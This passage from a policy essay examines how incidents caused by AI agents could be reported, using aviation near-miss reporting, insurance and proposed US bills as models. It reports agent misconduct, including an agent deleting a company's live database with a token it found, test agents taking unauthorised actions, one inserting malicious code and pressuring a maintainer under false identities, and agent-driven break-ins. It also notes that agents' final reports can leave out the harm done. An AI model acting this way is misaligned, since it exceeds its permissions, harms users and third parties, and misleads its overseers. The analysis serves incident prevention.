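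CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which set out how civilian federal agencies report incidents, offer a partial model. They have let an agency give the cause as unknown at first and update it later, but the field for the cause is called the "attack vector", which is an awkward label for an agent's mistake. Shaffer Shane suggested in 2024 that the UK government pilot an AI incident database, which could eventually collect all the reports that UK regulators receive.

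The strongest objection is that companies may not trust a shared intake. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed, and on what engineers knew at the time, is useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as well as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects several agencies to read its report has a reason to write less. Pustozerova and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone could attack a company to trigger a mandatory report that would expose its secrets.

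The law can reduce the first of these fears. CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure, stops the government from regulating or punishing a company on the basis of its report alone. Australia's "limited use obligation" restricts what officials may do with information that organisations voluntarily give the Australian Signals Directorate. Neither protection stops a customer from suing over the incident itself.

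Companies may also lose interest in the cause once their systems are running again, so the reporting channel needs a deadline for final reports and staff who follow up on missing ones.

The United States is building separate channels. According to National Law Review, the October guidance tells organisations to make their mandatory reports first, including cybersecurity reports to CISA, and then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. A company that doesn't yet know which kind of incident it has can start with CISA, but it doesn't have to report to NIST afterwards.

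### What the final report should contain

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to fill in the cause. They divide causes into three groups.

- **System factors** are features the agent brings to every job. They include its training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to one job. They include the way the user defined the task, the tools the agent could use and the information it came across.
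- **Cognitive errors** are the agent's failures during the job. It may overlook something, miss its significance, choose a bad course or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to classify behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

An incident can have causes in all three groups, and different parties can fix them.

The sample below shows how PocketOS could have reported the deletion in two stages.

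| Field | First report, Saturday 25 April | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | PocketOS, which ran the agent and lost the data | No change |
| Event | A live storage volume disappeared on Friday afternoon | One deletion request, completed in nine seconds |
| Effect | Three months of bookings missing | Data recovered by 27 April after a weekend of disruption |
| Others affected | Car rental firms and people collecting cars | No change |
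| Did an AI agent take the action? | Yes | Yes |
| Product and model | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | Exact version of the editor and its settings |
| Task | Routine work in the staging environment | Full instructions from the session log |
| Access used | A token from an unrelated file | The token covered the whole Railway account |
| Was there an attacker? | None suspected, not yet checked | None, if the log contains no hidden instruction |
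| System factors | Blank | The editor did not stop the request |
| Contextual factors | Blank | Powerful token within reach; no confirmation by the host |
| Cognitive errors | Blank | Chose deletion on an unchecked assumption |
| Changes since | Blank | Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to requests from programs |

The fields left blank on Saturday concern why the deletion happened. PocketOS already knew enough to fill in the others, and a supervisor could have used those alone to warn Railway's other customers.

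The final column depends on evidence that several companies hold. Ezell and colleagues want a report to name the exact model, its version and its tools, with sensitive logs redacted. Developers and operators would keep the complete prompts, tool responses, errors and reasoning for investigators who ask. They would also record how the agent gained access to each tool, which was the crucial detail in the PocketOS incident.

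In an activity log, only the model's reasoning (an imperfect record), its actions, and data such as timestamps help with all three groups of causes.

Companies may delete these logs too early. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. A firm that loses its database will usually ask for the log in time, but an organisation that learns months later that an agent entered its website may ask too late. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money or do other risky work.

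### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, was the response. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report unsafe events that did not end in an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because few pilots would admit a mistake to the agency that can take away their licence. NASA's analysts read each report, phone the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove the names. They send alerts about hazards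 and publish the anonymised reports in a database.

The FAA normally imposes no fine or suspension on a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, even if it learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

The case for something similar is strong. Another Railway customer had lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, but, as with United's near miss, the news didn't reach the people who needed it. A neutral body could have turned that customer's support thread into an alert for every company that gives agents access to cloud storage.

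Near misses also happen in tests. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use, but the attempt would still be worth reporting.

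Other parts of ASRS wouldn't transfer. Software engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer or a customer's lawyers, so a regulator's promise of leniency would matter less to them than to pilots. Pilots usually notice near misses, but a company may rely on its agent's final message, which can leave out the harm. Alerts could also go out of date quickly, because an agent's maker may change the model within weeks, while aircraft of one type stay much the same for years. Some reports, such as one about a nine-second deletion, would be hard to make anonymous.

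ASRS is voluntary and doesn't handle the worst events, because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point to a 2014 EU aviation rule that has both mandatory and voluntary reports, requires authorities to remove identities, and protects reporters from punishment for honest mistakes. They suggest a similar approach for the AI Act. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. This makes sense for agents because a company that has lost its customers' bookings should have to report it, while an engineer who spots a dangerous token before anything happens needs encouragement to report it.

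### Contracts, courts and insurers

The best argument for leaving the matter to private law is that whoever has to pay for the harm has a reason to prevent it. Private law can also compensate victims, which no incident register does. Cyber insurers already deal with harm that has no attacker, so they have a working model.

A cyber insurance policy typically covers income lost after a "security failure", such as an intrusion or malicious software. Many insurers also cover a "system failure", an unplanned outage not caused by an attack, though often with a lower limit or a longer wait before cover begins. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Companies insured only against security failures generally could not claim for lost income, because no attack had caused the crashes.

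Suppose a company loses $10,000 an hour for 40 hours after its database is deleted. Its insurance policy covers security failures up to $1 million after the first eight hours, and system failures up to $250,000 after the first 12. If an intruder deleted the data, the insurer counts 32 hours and pays $320,000. If the company's own AI agent deleted it, the insurer counts 28 hours, a loss of $280,000, and pays the $250,000 limit. The cause changes the payment by $70,000, but the company calls the same phone number on the first day either way. A reporting law could work similarly, with the damage triggering the report and the cause determining which agency follows up.

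The insurance model has gaps. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, so it would have needed a policy that also covers failures at suppliers. Small firms may have no cyber insurance at all. An unwanted purchase is neither a security failure nor a system failure.

Secrecy is the strongest objection to relying on private law. Insurers keep their claims data private and companies often settle lawsuits privately, so other firms learn little. Contracts also cap most claims by businesses. National Law Review expects the government's new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, which may at least give private parties shared terms.

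Courts also have trouble with break-ins by agents. Fischer and Presta note that the US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when a model chose the target. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill covers hacking incidents, so it would not help a company whose agent deleted its own database.

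### Who wants agents' incidents disclosed

Most proposals in 2026 came from US politicians after the Hugging Face break-in. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered a bill about models' dangerous capabilities that was introduced before the break-in, on 25 June. Clayton also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering mandatory reports from developers. Its recommendations are due 120 days after 4 October, around the beginning of February. Hoefer writes that the task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

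Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies with the largest AI systems to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form stop states from adding their own reporting duties, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

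Two other representatives, Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres, want a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* explains that the board would identify root causes without assigning liability. Whether it could examine an AI agent's mistake would depend on how the bill defines a cyber incident.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes the most detailed proposals. It recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and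 candid reports. These measures would have made a large difference in the Medicare case but would do much less for PocketOS, because they are aimed at frontier developers.

Industry proposals mostly concern large-scale risks or courtesy between companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading developers, focuses on large-scale risks to public safety and critical infrastructure. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that the system for disclosing software flaws is an imperfect but useful starting point, and that companies may need to warn the people using the software before they tell the public. Parnes, whose company sells cloud security, wants potential victims to keep their own logs of each agent's actions in a place the agent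 can't alter.

Australia was considering the question before the public knew about the Medicare access. On 18 September, six days before the prime minister's announcement, the journalist cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that proposed national rules could require companies to report such events.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, look furthest beyond the big developers, calling for independent incident reporting on open models and everyday agents. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread. No developer would have logs of such a model's actions. They also report that half of the agent tools people downloaded were meant for unconstrained environments, and that many were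 built for finance and business operations. An independent body that took reports from users of those tools could hear about a deleted booking system or an unwanted grocery order directly from the person affected.
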